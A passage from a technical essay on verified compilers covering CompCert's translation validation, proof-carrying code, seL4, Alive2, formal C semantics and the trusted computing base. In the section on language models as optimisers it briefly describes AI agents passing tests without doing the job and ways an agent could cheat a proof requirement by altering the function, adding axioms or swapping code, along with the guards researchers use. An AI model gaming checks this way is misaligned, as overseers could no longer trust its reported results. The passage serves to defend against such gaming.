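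Their checker first confirms that the remaining instructions match those of the source. It then works backwards through the code with a set of equations. The equation c = r1 means that the variable c in the source program must have the same value as register r1 in the compiled program at that point. For the two assignments above, the checker finds these equations:

| Before line | Accepted assignment | Rejected assignment |
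|---|---|---|
| 4 | c = r1 | c = r2 |
| 3 | a = r1, b = r2 | a = r1, b = r1 |
| 2 | a = r1 | impossible |
| 1 | none | |

Line 4 prints the right number only if c equals the register that the compiled code prints. Line 3 computes c, so the equation for c holds afterwards if a and b equal their registers beforehand. In the accepted version, line 2 establishes the equation for b and line 1 establishes the one for a, so no equations remain to check. In the rejected version, a must equal r1 after line 2, but line 2 puts a new value in r1 without changing a. The checker can't guarantee the equation, so it returns false.

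Spilling is easy to handle. If the allocator adds an instruction that copies r1 into a memory slot, the checker replaces the slot with r1 to get the equations that must hold before that instruction. For a loop, the checker repeats the calculation until the equations stop changing.

Ordinary C code nearly defeated this method. The following function resembles an example of Rideau and Leroy's:

```
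int split(int total, int people) {
    int share;
    if (people > 0) share = total / people;
    if (people > 0) return share;
    return 0;
}
```

The function always assigns `share` before reading it, but the checker doesn't detect that the two tests are the same. It analyses a path that skips the assignment and still returns `share`, which leaves an equation for `share` at the start of the function, where the variable has no value yet. A checker that required this equation to hold would reject correct code. Rideau and Leroy's checker can drop equations about variables that aren't parameters of the function. This is sound because a program that really read `share` before assigning it would have undefined behaviour, and the theorem doesn't cover such programs.

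CompCert has since adopted this approach. Its *Module Allocation* describes the pass as "register allocation by external oracle and a posteriori validation". The oracle is the unproved allocator, and the validation uses Rideau and Leroy's algorithm.

### Costs and rejected outputs

Register allocation is a useful case for comparing the designs, because researchers have built it in several ways. Blazy, Robillard and Appel went furthest with the first design and proved the colouring algorithm itself correct. Rideau and Leroy compare the amount of Coq proof needed for register allocation and spilling:

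| Method | Lines of proof |
|---|---|
| Check the colouring, prove everything else | 4,300 |
| Prove everything, including the colouring | more than 10,000 |
| Check the output of the whole pass | 900 |

The 900 lines also allow much better spilling methods than the simple one in the other two rows, because the checker accepts their output. But the full proof shows that register allocation never fails, which a checker for another program's output can't do.

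Course notes from the University of Washington describe the main trade-off, which is that developers write a proof once, while a check takes time on every compilation. In Rideau and Leroy's experiment, the check added only 20% to the time for register allocation and 6% to the whole compilation, and it has no effect on the speed of the compiled program. It raised no false alarms on CompCert's test suite, and it found several mistakes in their own allocator. They did not prove that false alarms never happen, and they remark that it is difficult even to state such a theorem formally.

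A checker also makes experiments quicker. A summer intern, who described the work in the Gallium post, replaced CompCert's allocator with one based on integer linear programming, an optimisation technique that is slow but can find very good solutions. The new allocator needed no proof, but the intern first had to update the checker because CompCert's languages and memory model had changed since Rideau and Leroy wrote it. The results on real benchmarks were mixed, and compiling them took about five minutes instead of two seconds, but a failed experiment of this kind takes a summer rather than several years.

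If the check fails during register allocation, CompCert aborts the compilation. The Gallium post acknowledges that this may frustrate users, though for flight software an error message is far better than wrong code. An optional optimisation can fail more gently, because the compiler can keep the code it started with:

```
optimise′(S) =  let C = optimise(S)
                if check(S, C) = true then C else S
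```

Any program preserves its own behaviour, so the result is correct whether or not the check succeeds. The compiler also never reports an error at this point, provided that the untrusted optimiser finishes. But the check could keep failing without anyone noticing, and the program would run more slowly. The compiler can't skip register allocation in the same way, because a processor can't run code that still has an unlimited number of variables. It would need a second, simpler allocator to fall back on.

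An unproved allocator also has to connect to the proved part of the compiler. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) lists some of CompCert's techniques for calling external algorithms as possible sources of wrong code.

### Proof-carrying code and other certificates

Checking is easier if the untrusted program supplies evidence. Rideau and Leroy's allocator, for example, also returns a map that pairs the instructions in its output with those in the source, so the checker doesn't have to search for the pairs. Such evidence, called a *certificate*, can range from a few hints to a complete proof.

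George Necula's *proof-carrying code*, from the 1990s, uses complete proofs. It is meant to let people safely run machine code from a stranger. The stranger compiles the program with a *certifying compiler*, which produces both the code and a proof that the code satisfies some specification, for instance that it never accesses memory outside its own area. The recipient checks the proof with a small program. As Leroy explains, the recipient doesn't have to trust the stranger, and nobody has to verify the compiler.

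Unlike semantic preservation, this guarantee is about the compiled code alone and doesn't relate it to any source program. A recipient who specified only memory safety would accept a sorting routine that returned its input unsorted, as long as it was memory-safe. Specifying only memory safety is reasonable for somebody who mainly wants to protect a machine from foreign code, but it doesn't help much if the code has to do a particular job.

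Certificates can also show that the output behaves as the source does, as in the AI-written compiler Axon. *Equality Saturation Checker*, a 2026 entry in Isabelle's public archive of proofs, contains a verified checker of this kind for optimisers based on *e-graphs*. An e-graph is a data structure that compactly stores many equivalent ways of writing an expression, so that an optimiser can pick the most efficient one. The certificate records which expressions the optimiser treated as equal and in what order, and the checker goes through this record. According to the entry, the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 helped with the proof engineering.

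### Checking GCC and LLVM from outside

Most software is built with unverified compilers, but translation validation can still give a guarantee for a particular program. It did so for seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose C code has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The original proof assumed that the C compiler worked correctly, but the developers used GCC, which is unverified. Gernot Heiser of the seL4 project argues that switching to CompCert would not have been enough, because its semantics of C differs from the one in the kernel's proof.

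In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein therefore checked the machine code that GCC had produced. They combined the C semantics from the existing kernel proof with a formal model of the ARM processor. Their tools translated each C function and its machine code into the same simple notation, then used *SMT solvers* to show that the two agree. An SMT solver is a program that determines whether a logical formula about numbers, memory and so on can be true. The two versions agree if no input satisfies the formula "the two versions behave differently". Loops took extra work because the tools had to find a relation between the two versions that holds on every iteration.

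When GCC 4.5.1 compiled the code at its first optimisation level, the method handled all the functions that the kernel proof covered, from about 9,500 lines of C. At the second level it handled most of them. Like the kernel proof, it left out assembly routines and direct access to hardware. A checker that fails on some functions is less of a problem for a kernel than for a general-purpose compiler, because the kernel's developers only need it to work on the binary they release. They can rewrite a function that fails the check or compile it with less optimisation.

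LLVM, the framework behind the Clang compiler, has a similar tool called Alive2, which Lopes, Regehr and colleagues presented in 2021. It compares a function before and after optimisation, using an SMT solver to look for an input on which the optimised version does something the original doesn't allow. But Alive2 itself has not been proved correct, and it examines loops only up to a fixed number of iterations. If it unrolls a loop ten times and the optimised code goes wrong on the hundredth iteration, it accepts the code, so the checker's theorem is false for Alive2 on some programs with loops.

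This makes Alive2 unsuitable as a final safeguard, but it is excellent at finding bugs. Its developers designed it to avoid false alarms, and they found 47 new bugs by running it on LLVM's unit tests. According to the University of Washington notes, it still regularly finds optimiser bugs in the current version of LLVM. *A Translation Validation Algorithm for LLVM Register Allocators*, by Lin, Kasampalis and Adve, describes a prototype that checks the output of LLVM's register allocation from outside the compiler, whichever algorithm produced it.

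### Automatic proofs for new compilers

The first design would be more attractive if the one-time proof took less work. *Pyrosome* (Jamner, Kammer and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work of extending a language. When a developer adds a feature, only its compilation needs a new proof, and the old theorem still covers everything else. Chlipala (2026) reports in *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs* that Jamner and others have built a tool that also automates the proof. It takes the definition of a compiler for a language new to the tool and proves the compiler correct without annotations to guide the proof. Earlier systems such as Cobalt and Rhodium did something similar, but each for one fixed language.

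Chlipala is careful to explain that these compilers don't look much like GCC or Clang. They translate functional languages in a series of stages, and each stage checks that the program still obeys a system of types that rules out crashes. One stage makes the order of function calls explicit. In Chlipala's example, a function that squares a number begins as

```
def square(x):
    return x * x
```

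and becomes

```
def square(x, k):
    k(x * x)
```

The extra argument k is a function that represents the rest of the program. The new version of `square` passes its result to k instead of returning it, which is closer to how a processor jumps from one piece of code to the next. When a function uses variables defined outside it, a later stage packs those variables into an explicit argument. Rules like these apply the same way to every program, so they suit a tool that searches for proofs by rewriting expressions. Even with the tool, people still have to prove things about optimisers like those in CompCert, many of which depend on an analysis of the particular program.

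### Language models as untrusted optimisers

A language model suits the role of the untrusted program in the second design, because it can find optimisations that no compiler has but also makes mistakes. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) surveys several systems that use Alive2 to check code from language models. In one of them, LLM-Vectorizer, Alive2 accepted only 38.2% of the test programs. Another system, T-LLM, combines a bounded checker with a second language model that judges whether two programs are equivalent, and it accepts 33.8% of incorrect outputs. No theorem connects the second model's judgement to the behaviour of the code, so it is a poor replacement for a verified checker.

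Most optimisers of this kind rely on tests, which language models can learn to pass without doing the job. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the programs for graphics processors that one optimisation system had accepted. They therefore ask an AI agent for two things, a faster version f′ of an existing function f, and a proof in Lean of the following statement:

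```
for every input x:   f(x) = f′(x)
```

Lean's kernel checks the proof, so the researchers don't need a separate checker for each kind of optimisation. As in proof-carrying code, the proof is the certificate, but here the specification is the original function. An agent can change the whole algorithm, whereas CompCert can only apply optimisations its developers built in.

An agent could still try to get around the requirement by changing f, adding the desired conclusion as an axiom, or proving a theorem about one function and running another. Ye and colleagues guard against each of these. They insert the agent's work into a fresh copy of the program, where f and the functions that call it are byte-for-byte identical to the original. They allow only three standard Lean axioms. They also forbid features that replace the proved function with other code, and proof steps that rely on running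 compiled code instead of on the kernel.

The agents, which used the model GPT-5.6 Sol, worked on 189 small functions from a benchmark called Verina and produced faster versions, with proofs, of 156. One function finds the longest increasing sequence of numbers in a list, keeping their order but allowing gaps. The original tries both taking and skipping each number, so the work can double with every number added to the list. The agent's version fills in a table that records the best sequence starting at each position, and it ran more than 4,000 times faster in the test. For the proof, the agent had to show that each table entry agrees with the original search for every possible previous number, which was harder than writing the code.

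Gains that large were rare. Thirty-eight functions became more than twice as fast, but the median speedup was only about 12%. For the 33 functions without a faster proved version, Ye and colleagues count the original, so the only harm from a failed attempt is wasted computing time.

They also wanted to try complete applications, but few exist in Lean, so their agents first translated programs from C, C++, Go and Rust, using tests to compare the translations with the originals. Across forty programs, the translations passed 87.68% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. The agents then made 92 proved optimisations to seventeen of these programs, and 47 of 51 typical tasks ran faster. The average gain was 12%, because the programs spent much of their running time in code that the agents had not changed. The optimised applications still ran at only about a seventh of the speed of the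 originals.

The proofs also don't cover the translation from the original program into Lean. If a translation drops a rare command-line option, the proof guarantees that the faster version drops it as well. The same applies to any mistake in the function an agent starts from, so an agent that optimised the evaluator for the arithmetic language would have to keep 4 as the answer to (3 − 5) + 4. Using existing code as the specification avoids writing a new one and is usually what people want for optimisation, but it doesn't help find mistakes in that code.

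Equality is also sometimes too strict. Adding floating-point numbers in a different order may be faster, but it can change the rounding, so the two versions are not equal even if every user would accept either. The study also excludes functions that read files or use a network, because Lean doesn't define what those operations do. Ye and colleagues suggest allowing small differences in the results and adding formal models of input and output. Both would let agents optimise more code, but somebody would then have to decide which differences are acceptable and state that correctly.

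## The definition of the source language as specification

CompCert's theorem relates compiled code to a program in *CompCert C*, a subset of C for which its developers wrote a formal semantics. Nobody can prove that a mathematical definition agrees with the English text of the C standard, so people can only check the semantics by reading and testing. Anyone who relies on the theorem must also trust, without proof, that the compiler turns the program's text into the right CompCert C program and that the semantics gives that program the meaning its author intended.

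### From the text file to the start of the proof

A C file is a sequence of characters, but the semantics applies to an *abstract syntax tree*. In such a tree, `a + b * c` is a plus with `a` on one side and the product of `b` and `c` on the other. Monniaux and Boulmé describe how CompCert gets from one to the other:

| Step | What it does | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | inserts header files and expands macros | no |
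| Lexing | groups characters into names, numbers and symbols | no |
| Pre-parsing | works out which names stand for types | no |
| Parsing | builds the tree | yes, against a formal grammar |
| Elaboration | simplifies the tree and adds types | no |
| Type checking | confirms that the types fit together | yes |

The pre-parser is needed because C's grammar alone doesn't determine how to parse some statements. The line `a * b;` is a multiplication if `a` is a variable, but it declares `b` as a pointer if `a` is the name of a type.

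CompCert's developers added the verified parser in 2014 and the verified type checker in 2015. Both help, but neither shows that the syntax tree means what the source text means. The parser's theorem takes the grammar as given, and the type checker accepts any tree whose types are consistent, including the tree of a different program.

Most of the remaining risk is in elaboration, which must apply the standard's many rules about scope, conversions and initial values. For example, C lets a programmer declare a variable inside a loop with the same name as one outside it. According to CompCert's developers, this first part of the compiler renames such variables and moves them to the level of the whole function. If it confused two of them, it could produce a well-typed program that behaves differently from the original, and the verified passes would translate that program faithfully.

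### Differences between CompCert C and the standard

Monniaux and Boulmé describe a real error of this kind from CompCert's history, which affected programs like this one:

```
char t[3] = "ab";

int main() {
    char t[4] = "abc", s[sizeof(t)];
    return sizeof(s);
}
```

The program has two arrays called `t`, a global one of three bytes and a local one of four. The local `t` is declared before `s` on the same line, so under the standard the `t` in `sizeof(t)` is the local one and `s` has four bytes. CompCert looked up `t` as if the local array did not exist yet, so it found the global one and gave `s` three bytes. The compiled program returned 3 instead of 4.

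The theorem held throughout, since the tree that reached the verified part and the compiled code both had a three-byte array. The error could also do more damage than a wrong return value. If the program went on to copy all four bytes of `t` into `s`, the standard would allow it, and a tool that checked the source text would report the program as safe. But in the tree, the fourth write would go past the end of `s`. That is undefined behaviour, so CompCert's guarantee would no longer apply from that point.

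According to the CompCert changelog (2025), version 3.6 corrected the handling of declarations that depend on earlier ones in the same sequence, which appears to be the fix. Later versions corrected other front-end errors. Version 3.15 corrected the scope of parameters in functions that return pointers to functions, and version 3.17, from February 2026, corrected how `switch` statements convert the values in their `case` labels. Some front-end errors only make the compiler reject a valid program. Version 3.12, for example, put nested initial values in the wrong order, which made a later pass fail. Monniaux and Boulmé call the two elaboration bugs they discuss corner cases that should be rare in real programs, which would explain why the bugs went unnoticed for so long.

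One of these two bugs concerned a construct for which C99, the version of the standard that CompCert mainly follows, had no rule. CompCert and other compilers accepted structures with nameless members, but they treated them differently when setting initial values. Consider this declaration:

```
struct { int a; int; int b; } v = {1, 2};
```

If a compiler ignores the nameless member, `b` starts as 2, but if it counts that member, the member gets the 2 and `b` starts as 0. In version 3.10, CompCert's developers chose to ignore such members. They had no text to formalise, and the only sensible specification was what other compilers did.

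The bit-field problem lies in the semantics itself. A *bit-field* is a member of a structure that takes up only a few bits of a machine word, so that several can share one word. In this fragment, `ready` is a single bit:

```
struct { unsigned ready : 1; } p;
p.ready = 1;
if (p.ready) start();
```

A processor can't write one bit on its own, so the compiled code reads the whole word, changes the lowest bit and writes the word back:

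```
word = (word & ~1) | 1
```

The program sets the lowest bit of `word` without first giving `word` a value. On a real machine, that bit is now 1 whatever the other 31 bits contain, so the program calls `start`. CompCert's semantics, however, represents the whole word as a single value, "undefined", and any bitwise operation on "undefined" gives "undefined". The bit the program has just set is therefore also undefined, and the `if` has undefined behaviour.

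ghost (2015), in *Bit-field initialization for automatic-storage variables*, reported the problem to CompCert's developers with a similar program, whose compiled code ran as expected. At that time an unverified step rewrote bit-fields as ordinary arithmetic before the proof began. In version 3.10 the developers gave bit-fields a formal semantics and proved their translation correct. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that this did not remove the problem, because a fix would need a model of memory that records each bit separately. They know of no pass that turns it into wrong code. But somebody could write a pass that replaces the "undefined" word with an arbitrary number, prove the pass correct, and so break programs like this one.

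Other people who formalise C run into the same difficulty. *Part 6* of a blog series on smtgcc, a checker for GCC's optimisations, describes a version of the checker that wrongly reported a miscompilation because it treated two uninitialised variables as possibly different (kristerw, 2026). The next version records every bit as 0, 1 or "indefinite".

### What the standard leaves open

The C standard deliberately doesn't fix the meaning of every program. *Formal C Semantics* (Krebbers, Leroy and Wiedijk, 2014) distinguishes three cases. Behaviour is *unspecified* if the compiler may choose between several possibilities each time, as with the order of evaluation in `a() + b() + c()`. It is *implementation-defined* if the compiler's makers must also document the choice, as with the size of an `int`. It is *undefined* if the standard imposes no requirements.

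A formal semantics of the C standard differs from a formal semantics of one compiler's C. CompCert's developers had to pick a size for `int`, and they defined signed overflow to wrap around. A proof that a program is correct under CompCert C's semantics may rely on both facts. The proof carries over to the code CompCert generates, but it may not hold for the code GCC generates.

Krebbers and Wiedijk wanted a semantics of C that covers every compiler that follows the standard, so their project, first called Formalin, has to leave open everything the standard leaves open. In *Formalizing C in Coq* (2014), they turned the semantics, by then called CH2O, into an interpreter that can run C programs. They also hoped to prove that CompCert C is one of the versions of C that CH2O allows. This requires CompCert C to define everything that CH2O defines, and in two places it did not.

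One was a very common way of going through an array:

```
int *end = p + n;
while (p < end) { *p = *p + 1; p++; }
```

The pointer `end` points just past the last element. The standard permits this as long as the program doesn't read or write there. In CompCert 1.12 and earlier, comparing `p` with `end` was undefined behaviour, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any program that ran this loop.

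CompCert's developers had a reason for the restriction. In their semantics, each variable has its own block of memory, and a pointer consists of a block and a position within it. Now take two variables and a strange test:

```
int x, y;
if (&x + 1 == &y) printf("adjacent");
```

In the source program, a pointer just past the end of `x` and a pointer to `y` belong to different blocks and are unequal. But the compiler later puts `x` and `y` into a single stack block, where the two addresses may be the same. An equality test would then change from false to true during compilation, and semantic preservation would fail. The early versions avoided this by leaving every comparison with an end-of-array pointer undefined.

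Krebbers found a narrower rule, which CompCert adopted in 1.13. Two pointers into the same block may be compared even if one of them is just past the end, but pointers into different blocks may not. This makes the loop legal and leaves the strange test undefined. The standard defines that test as true exactly when `y` happens to follow `x` in memory. Krebbers and colleagues knowingly depart from the standard here because they prefer a rule that stays valid under compilation. The choice is good for programmers, who can use the comparison in the loop and rarely need the other one. But it also shows that CompCert C was shaped partly by what its developers could prove about the compiler, and not only by the standard.

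CompCert's definition of C also did not let a program copy a structure byte by byte if the structure contained a pointer. CompCert stores a pointer as symbolic fragments instead of numbers, and a program could not read one fragment on its own. Krebbers explains in Gallium's *Bytes and pointers in CompCert* that programmers therefore could not write their own version of `memcpy`, the standard copying function, for such data. Krebbers and colleagues wrote an extension that allows the copying, but adding 0 to one of the pointer's bytes is still undefined.

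No formal semantics can agree with the standard everywhere, because the standard is not entirely consistent. Krebbers and colleagues cite an official defect report according to which the standard describes data in two incompatible ways: as plain bits and bytes, and more abstractly, to give compilers room to optimise. Where the two conflict, their own semantics makes the behaviour undefined. This is the cautious choice for proving programs correct, since a program that passes should be safe under either reading, but it is less cautious for a compiler, which may do anything when behaviour is undefined.

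Practising programmers go by yet another version of C. *Into the Depths of C* (Memarian, Matthiesen et al., 2016), the main paper of the Cerberus project at Cambridge, says that the C that systems programmers assume and the C that compilers implement have diverged from the standard and from each other. In 2015 the project surveyed C programmers, many of them experts on compilers or operating systems, and received 323 responses. When asked what happens if a program reads an uninitialised variable, 43% answered that the compiler may do anything, and 35% expected an arbitrary value that stays the same on later reads. Nearly half thought that a program can subtract the addresses of two separately allocated objects and use the difference to get from one to the other. The standard doesn't allow this, but respondents pointed out that Linux and FreeBSD rely on it.

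Cerberus has since produced a formal semantics that tries to capture C as people use it. A 2019 paper from the project covers *pointer provenance*, the question of whether a pointer's meaning depends on the object it came from as well as on its numerical address. The paper went to the C standards committee as a working document, so formal work on C can influence the standard's English text as well as follow it.

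### Heiser's objection

These disagreements matter most when somebody wants to combine two proofs. The seL4 kernel's proof is in Isabelle, and CompCert's is in Coq. Heiser objects to relying on CompCert to get verified machine code for the kernel, because "we cannot be certain that its assumptions on C semantics are the same".

The gap is easy to see if one writes down what each proof provides. Let S be the kernel's source code, C the compiled code and Σ the set of behaviours that the kernel's specification allows:

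```
seL4's proof:      behaviours of S in seL4's semantics  ⊆  Σ
CompCert's proof:  behaviours of C  ⊆  behaviours of S in CompCert's semantics
```

To conclude that the behaviours of C are in Σ, one needs a third statement:

```
missing:  behaviours of S in CompCert's semantics  ⊆  behaviours of S in seL4's semantics
```

If this were true, it would also show that S is safe in CompCert's semantics, which CompCert's theorem requires. But nobody has proved it. In the example with `sizeof(t)`, a program proof that followed the standard would assume four bytes while the compiler allocated three. The program proof and the compiler proof would both be valid, but the compiled program could still violate its specification.

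Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, explain why the missing statement is hard to prove. They had compiled seL4 with CompCert and found the result unsatisfactory. They worried most about places where the kernel deliberately breaks the standard's rules to do low-level work. seL4's semantics treats memory as a function from 32-bit addresses to bytes, while CompCert's divides it into separate blocks, so some of the kernel's operations on raw memory are defined in the first but undefined in the second. The logics of Coq and Isabelle are also not directly compatible. Finally, seL4's semantics translates much of each C program directly into Isabelle's mathematical functions, so there is no single definition of the language to compare with CompCert's, and the comparison would have to be repeated for every program.

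Heiser's objection concerns a possible mismatch, not an observed miscompilation. It is still serious for a project like seL4, which aims to leave no step that must be taken on trust. The objection doesn't arise for an ordinary C program without a proof of its own, but the programmer is worse off, because the only source semantics is the programmer's own understanding of C, and no theorem connects that to CompCert C.

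### When both proofs use the same semantics

Sewell and colleagues closed the gap by checking GCC's output against the same semantics that the kernel proof already used. The argument then has only two steps. Here M is the shared semantics:

```
program proof:   behaviours of S in M  ⊆  Σ
compiler proof:  behaviours of C       ⊆  behaviours of S in M
together:        behaviours of C       ⊆  Σ
```

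M doesn't appear in the last line. It is now an intermediate language, like those between CompCert's passes, so a mistake in it can't make the conclusion false. Sewell and colleagues therefore remark that it no longer matters whether their C semantics, or GCC, agrees with the C standard. The two proofs only need to use the same C semantics. The program that reads the C text into Isabelle is also outside the trusted base, because both proofs start from its output. If it translated a line of the kernel incorrectly, either the kernel proof would fail or the error would be harmless.

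For example, suppose somebody using the arithmetic compiler wants a program that leaves 2 on the stack, and writes (3 − 5) + 4. The compiler's proof succeeds even though subtraction stops at 0. But the program's author also has to prove that the result is 2, and this proof fails because the evaluator returns 4. The author can write (3 + 4) − 5 instead, which evaluates to 2 even with the odd subtraction. The proof then succeeds, and the compiled code leaves 2 on the stack. The author had to rewrite the expression, but the odd definition did not lead to a wrong result.

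The definition of the machine still has to match the real machine, because no lower layer would expose an error in it. The specification also has to state the desired result independently of the source language. If the author had specified "the value of (3 − 5) + 4", the proof would have succeeded with 4 as the result.

Connecting two proofs can take some work. GCC optimises on the assumption that a program never uses the same memory address for two incompatible types, such as an integer and a floating-point number. Sewell and colleagues had to strengthen the checks in the kernel's semantics so that their tools could use this assumption too. The developers of the kernel proof then have to show that each check succeeds, and so prove that the kernel satisfies GCC's assumption. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* reports that other researchers have since developed similar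 tools for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

The Verified Software Toolchain, which Andrew Appel's group at Princeton built in Coq, applies the same idea to CompCert. It is a logic for proving C programs correct, and the group proved it sound with respect to CompCert's semantics of Clight. The group has worked with CompCert's developers since 2006 to make the toolchain and the compiler fit together. CompCert's clightgen tool writes out the Clight version of a program for people to verify, so an elaboration error like the one with `sizeof(t)` would be part of the program they reason about. If their specification required `s` to hold four bytes, they would notice that it held three.

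People who use other verification tools can get part of this benefit. CompCert can print its CompCert C version of a program as ordinary C text, and its developers suggest running analysers on that text instead of on the original. This exposes errors in elaboration, but the analyser and CompCert may still interpret the printed text differently, so Heiser's gap remains open.

Vélus moves the starting point further up. It is a verified compiler for part of Lustre, a language for control software in which a program is a set of equations about sequences of values. For instance, the equation

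```
count = 0 fby (count + 1)
```

defines the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on, where `fby` means "followed by". Monniaux and Boulmé cite Vélus as an example of a code generator that feeds directly into one of CompCert's intermediate languages. The C text, its parser and its elaboration are no longer involved, and the semantics of C sits in the middle of the proof, where mistakes in it can't invalidate the theorem. The semantics of Lustre takes its place as the definition that somebody has to get right, unless the Lustre program has a proof of its own.

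### A verified Dafny compiler and verifier

Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, build both halves of such a chain for one language. In Dafny, programmers write specifications next to their code. A method that swaps two elements of an array, for example, can include this line:

```
ensures a[i] == old(a[j]) && a[j] == old(a[i])
```

The specification requires each position to end up with the value the other had before. Dafny's verifier turns the code and its annotations into *verification conditions*, logical statements that together imply that the code meets its specification, and an SMT solver tries to prove them. A separate compiler translates the code. Neither the verifier nor the compiler has been proved correct, and researchers have found bugs in both that undermine the guarantee.

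Nezamabadi and colleagues defined a semantics for a subset of Dafny with loops, arrays and recursive methods, and used it to prove two new tools correct in HOL4. One generates verification conditions, and the other compiles Dafny to CakeML, a functional language that already has a verified compiler to machine code. They compiled and ran 18 small programs this way, including binary search.

Proving the compiler from Dafny to CakeML correct required handling differences between the two languages. In the semantics used for the proof, Dafny evaluates expressions from left to right, while CakeML evaluates them from right to left, so the compiler has to enforce Dafny's order. The proof would have failed if the compiler had not done this.

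The semantics that Nezamabadi and colleagues use also differs from Dafny's reference manual, which says that a new array contains arbitrary values until the program fills it. They give every element a fixed default value, because arbitrary choices would have complicated the semantics. A programmer could rely on this default without noticing. The program would still work with their compiler, which follows the same semantics, but it might fail with another Dafny compiler. The shared semantics therefore protects only programs compiled with the verified tools.

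Dafny's semantics does not drop out as completely as seL4's, because it also determines what the specification means. The seL4 developers wrote their specification directly in Isabelle, whereas the `ensures` line above consists of Dafny expressions. Suppose a method swaps two elements of the array `a` and then declares an integer variable also called `a`. If `a` in the `ensures` line referred to the new variable, the line would no longer be about the array. Nezamabadi and colleagues avoid this by having the semantics look up parameters in `ensures` lines as they were when the method began. If both tools had followed a wrong choice here, the proofs would not have exposed it.

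The program text also passes through an unverified front end, an extended version of Dafny's existing one. If the front end mistranslated the code, verification would probably fail because the code would no longer meet its specification. But the specification passes through the same front end. If an `ensures` clause were dropped there, the remaining proof would be valid but would guarantee less than the programmer specified. To rule this out, somebody has to read the specification in the form in which it reaches HOL4.

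## What must be trusted outside the proof

A verified compiler's *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. It includes the semantics of the source language. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, follows Kumar in dividing a trusted base into formal models (such as a definition of the processor), unmodelled components (such as the linker), and the tools that check the proof. Monniaux and Boulmé examined CompCert's trusted base and the record of the compiler's bug fixes. Most of the bugs they list were in the compilation steps immediately after those the proof covers.

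### From the last verified pass to machine code

CompCert's last verified pass produces neither machine code nor text. It builds a data structure that lists each function's instructions, and unverified programs do the rest:

| Step | Program |
|---|---|
| Replace pseudo-instructions with real ones | CompCert's own OCaml code |
| Print the instructions as assembly text | CompCert's own OCaml code |
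| Turn the text into machine code | an assembler, for example GCC's |
| Join the program to its libraries | a linker, for example GCC's |

The printer has one case for each instruction, and mistakes in two of these cases produced wrong code. A *fused multiply-add* instruction computes a × b + c in one step, and CompCert printed some of these instructions with their operands in the wrong order. Swapping the 3 and 4 in 2 × 3 + 4, for example, changes the result from 10 to 11. The other mistake was in CompCert-KVX, a version of CompCert with extra optimisations and support for the Kalray KVX processor. The instruction `nand` computes `a & b` and then flips every bit, but the compiler printed it as `and`, which leaves out the flip.

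Both mistakes went unnoticed for some time because few programs need these instructions. CompCert emits the affected multiply-adds only if the C programmer explicitly requests them, and developers found the `nand` error when they compiled randomly generated programs.

A misprint that produces an invalid instruction does no harm, because the assembler rejects it. Early versions of CompCert for the PowerPC sometimes produced an address offset too large for its instruction, and the assembler rejected the code. Similar errors later appeared in CompCert on 64-bit ARM processors and in CakeML on MIPS-64. Monniaux and Boulmé take these errors as a warning, because an assembler might accept some other wrong number.

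*Pseudo-instructions* stand for short sequences of real instructions that reserve stack space, copy a block of memory or jump through a table of addresses. Their expansion is unverified partly because CompCert's semantics can't easily express it. For example, the semantics divides memory into separate blocks, whereas a processor reserves stack space by subtracting from a single number, the stack pointer.

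The worst bug in this layer was in the memory-copy routine. The routine loads each piece of data into a temporary register and stores it at the destination, so it has to check which registers already hold the two addresses. The second column shows what can happen if the temporary register is the one that holds the source address:

```
separate register         shared register
t = load [src]            src = load [src]
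store t at [dst]          store src at [dst]
t = load [src + 4]        src = load [src + 4]
```

The first line of the second column overwrites the address, so the third line reads from the wrong place. CompCert's test for shared registers was incorrect on four architectures (32-bit and 64-bit ARM, PowerPC and RISC-V), so CompCert generated wrong code, which the assembler and linker accepted.

Monniaux and Boulmé mention no case in which an assembler or linker produced wrong code. People who don't want to trust these programs can, for certain processors, use a tool from AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, to compare the finished binary with CompCert's code. Researchers have also built a verified assembler for the x86.

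### Wrongly listed registers

CompCert's assembly semantics lists the registers that each pseudo-instruction may overwrite. The OCaml code that expands these pseudo-instructions is in a different file, and developers have to keep the two consistent by hand. Monniaux and Boulmé found that several lists had been incomplete on both kinds of ARM processor and on RISC-V. None of these errors seems to have caused a miscompilation, because CompCert never kept a value it still needed in one of the omitted registers, but a new optimisation could have made it do so.

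On these processors, a function call instruction puts the *return address*, the place to continue afterwards, in a register. A function that calls other functions must save this address in memory, because each call overwrites the register. A *leaf function* calls no others, so a compiler can skip saving and restoring the address. CompCert does this only in part, and only on the PowerPC.

Suppose a developer adds this optimisation for RISC-V, where the return address is in a register called `ra`. One of the incomplete lists leaves out `ra`, although the expansion uses it as its temporary register. Here is a leaf function that copies eight bytes:

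| In the semantics | On the processor |
|---|---|
| copy 8 bytes from `src` to `dst`, leaving `ra` unchanged | `ra` = load [`src`] |
| | store `ra` at [`dst`] |
| jump to the address in `ra` | jump to the address in `ra` |

The developer has to prove that `ra` still contains the return address when the function ends. This is easy because, according to the semantics, no instruction in the function changes `ra`. The kernel accepts the proof, and the optimisation is correct for a machine on which copying does not change `ra`. On the real processor, `ra` contains the eight bytes of data, so the function jumps to whatever address they represent. If the data came from a network, the sender could choose that address.

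Testing a leaf function that copied memory would have exposed the error quickly. More proof would not have helped, since every theorem was already valid. Monniaux and Boulmé suggest replacing each complicated pseudo-instruction with several simple ones, each with a fixed expansion and a fixed list of overwritten registers. Verified code would choose among them, and developers could test each expansion separately.

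### Where the machine model is wrong or silent

The KVX processor has a *speculative load*, an instruction that returns 0 if the address is invalid, where an ordinary load would stop the program. The developers of CompCert-KVX copied this rule from the processor's documentation into their semantics, but the semantics and the processor differ on which addresses are invalid. In CompCert's semantics, an address just past the end of an array is invalid. The processor only checks whether the address belongs to a page of memory that the program may use, and the end of an array is usually in the middle of a page. A speculative load from just past the end then returns whatever is stored next to the array, instead of the 0 that the semantics specifies.

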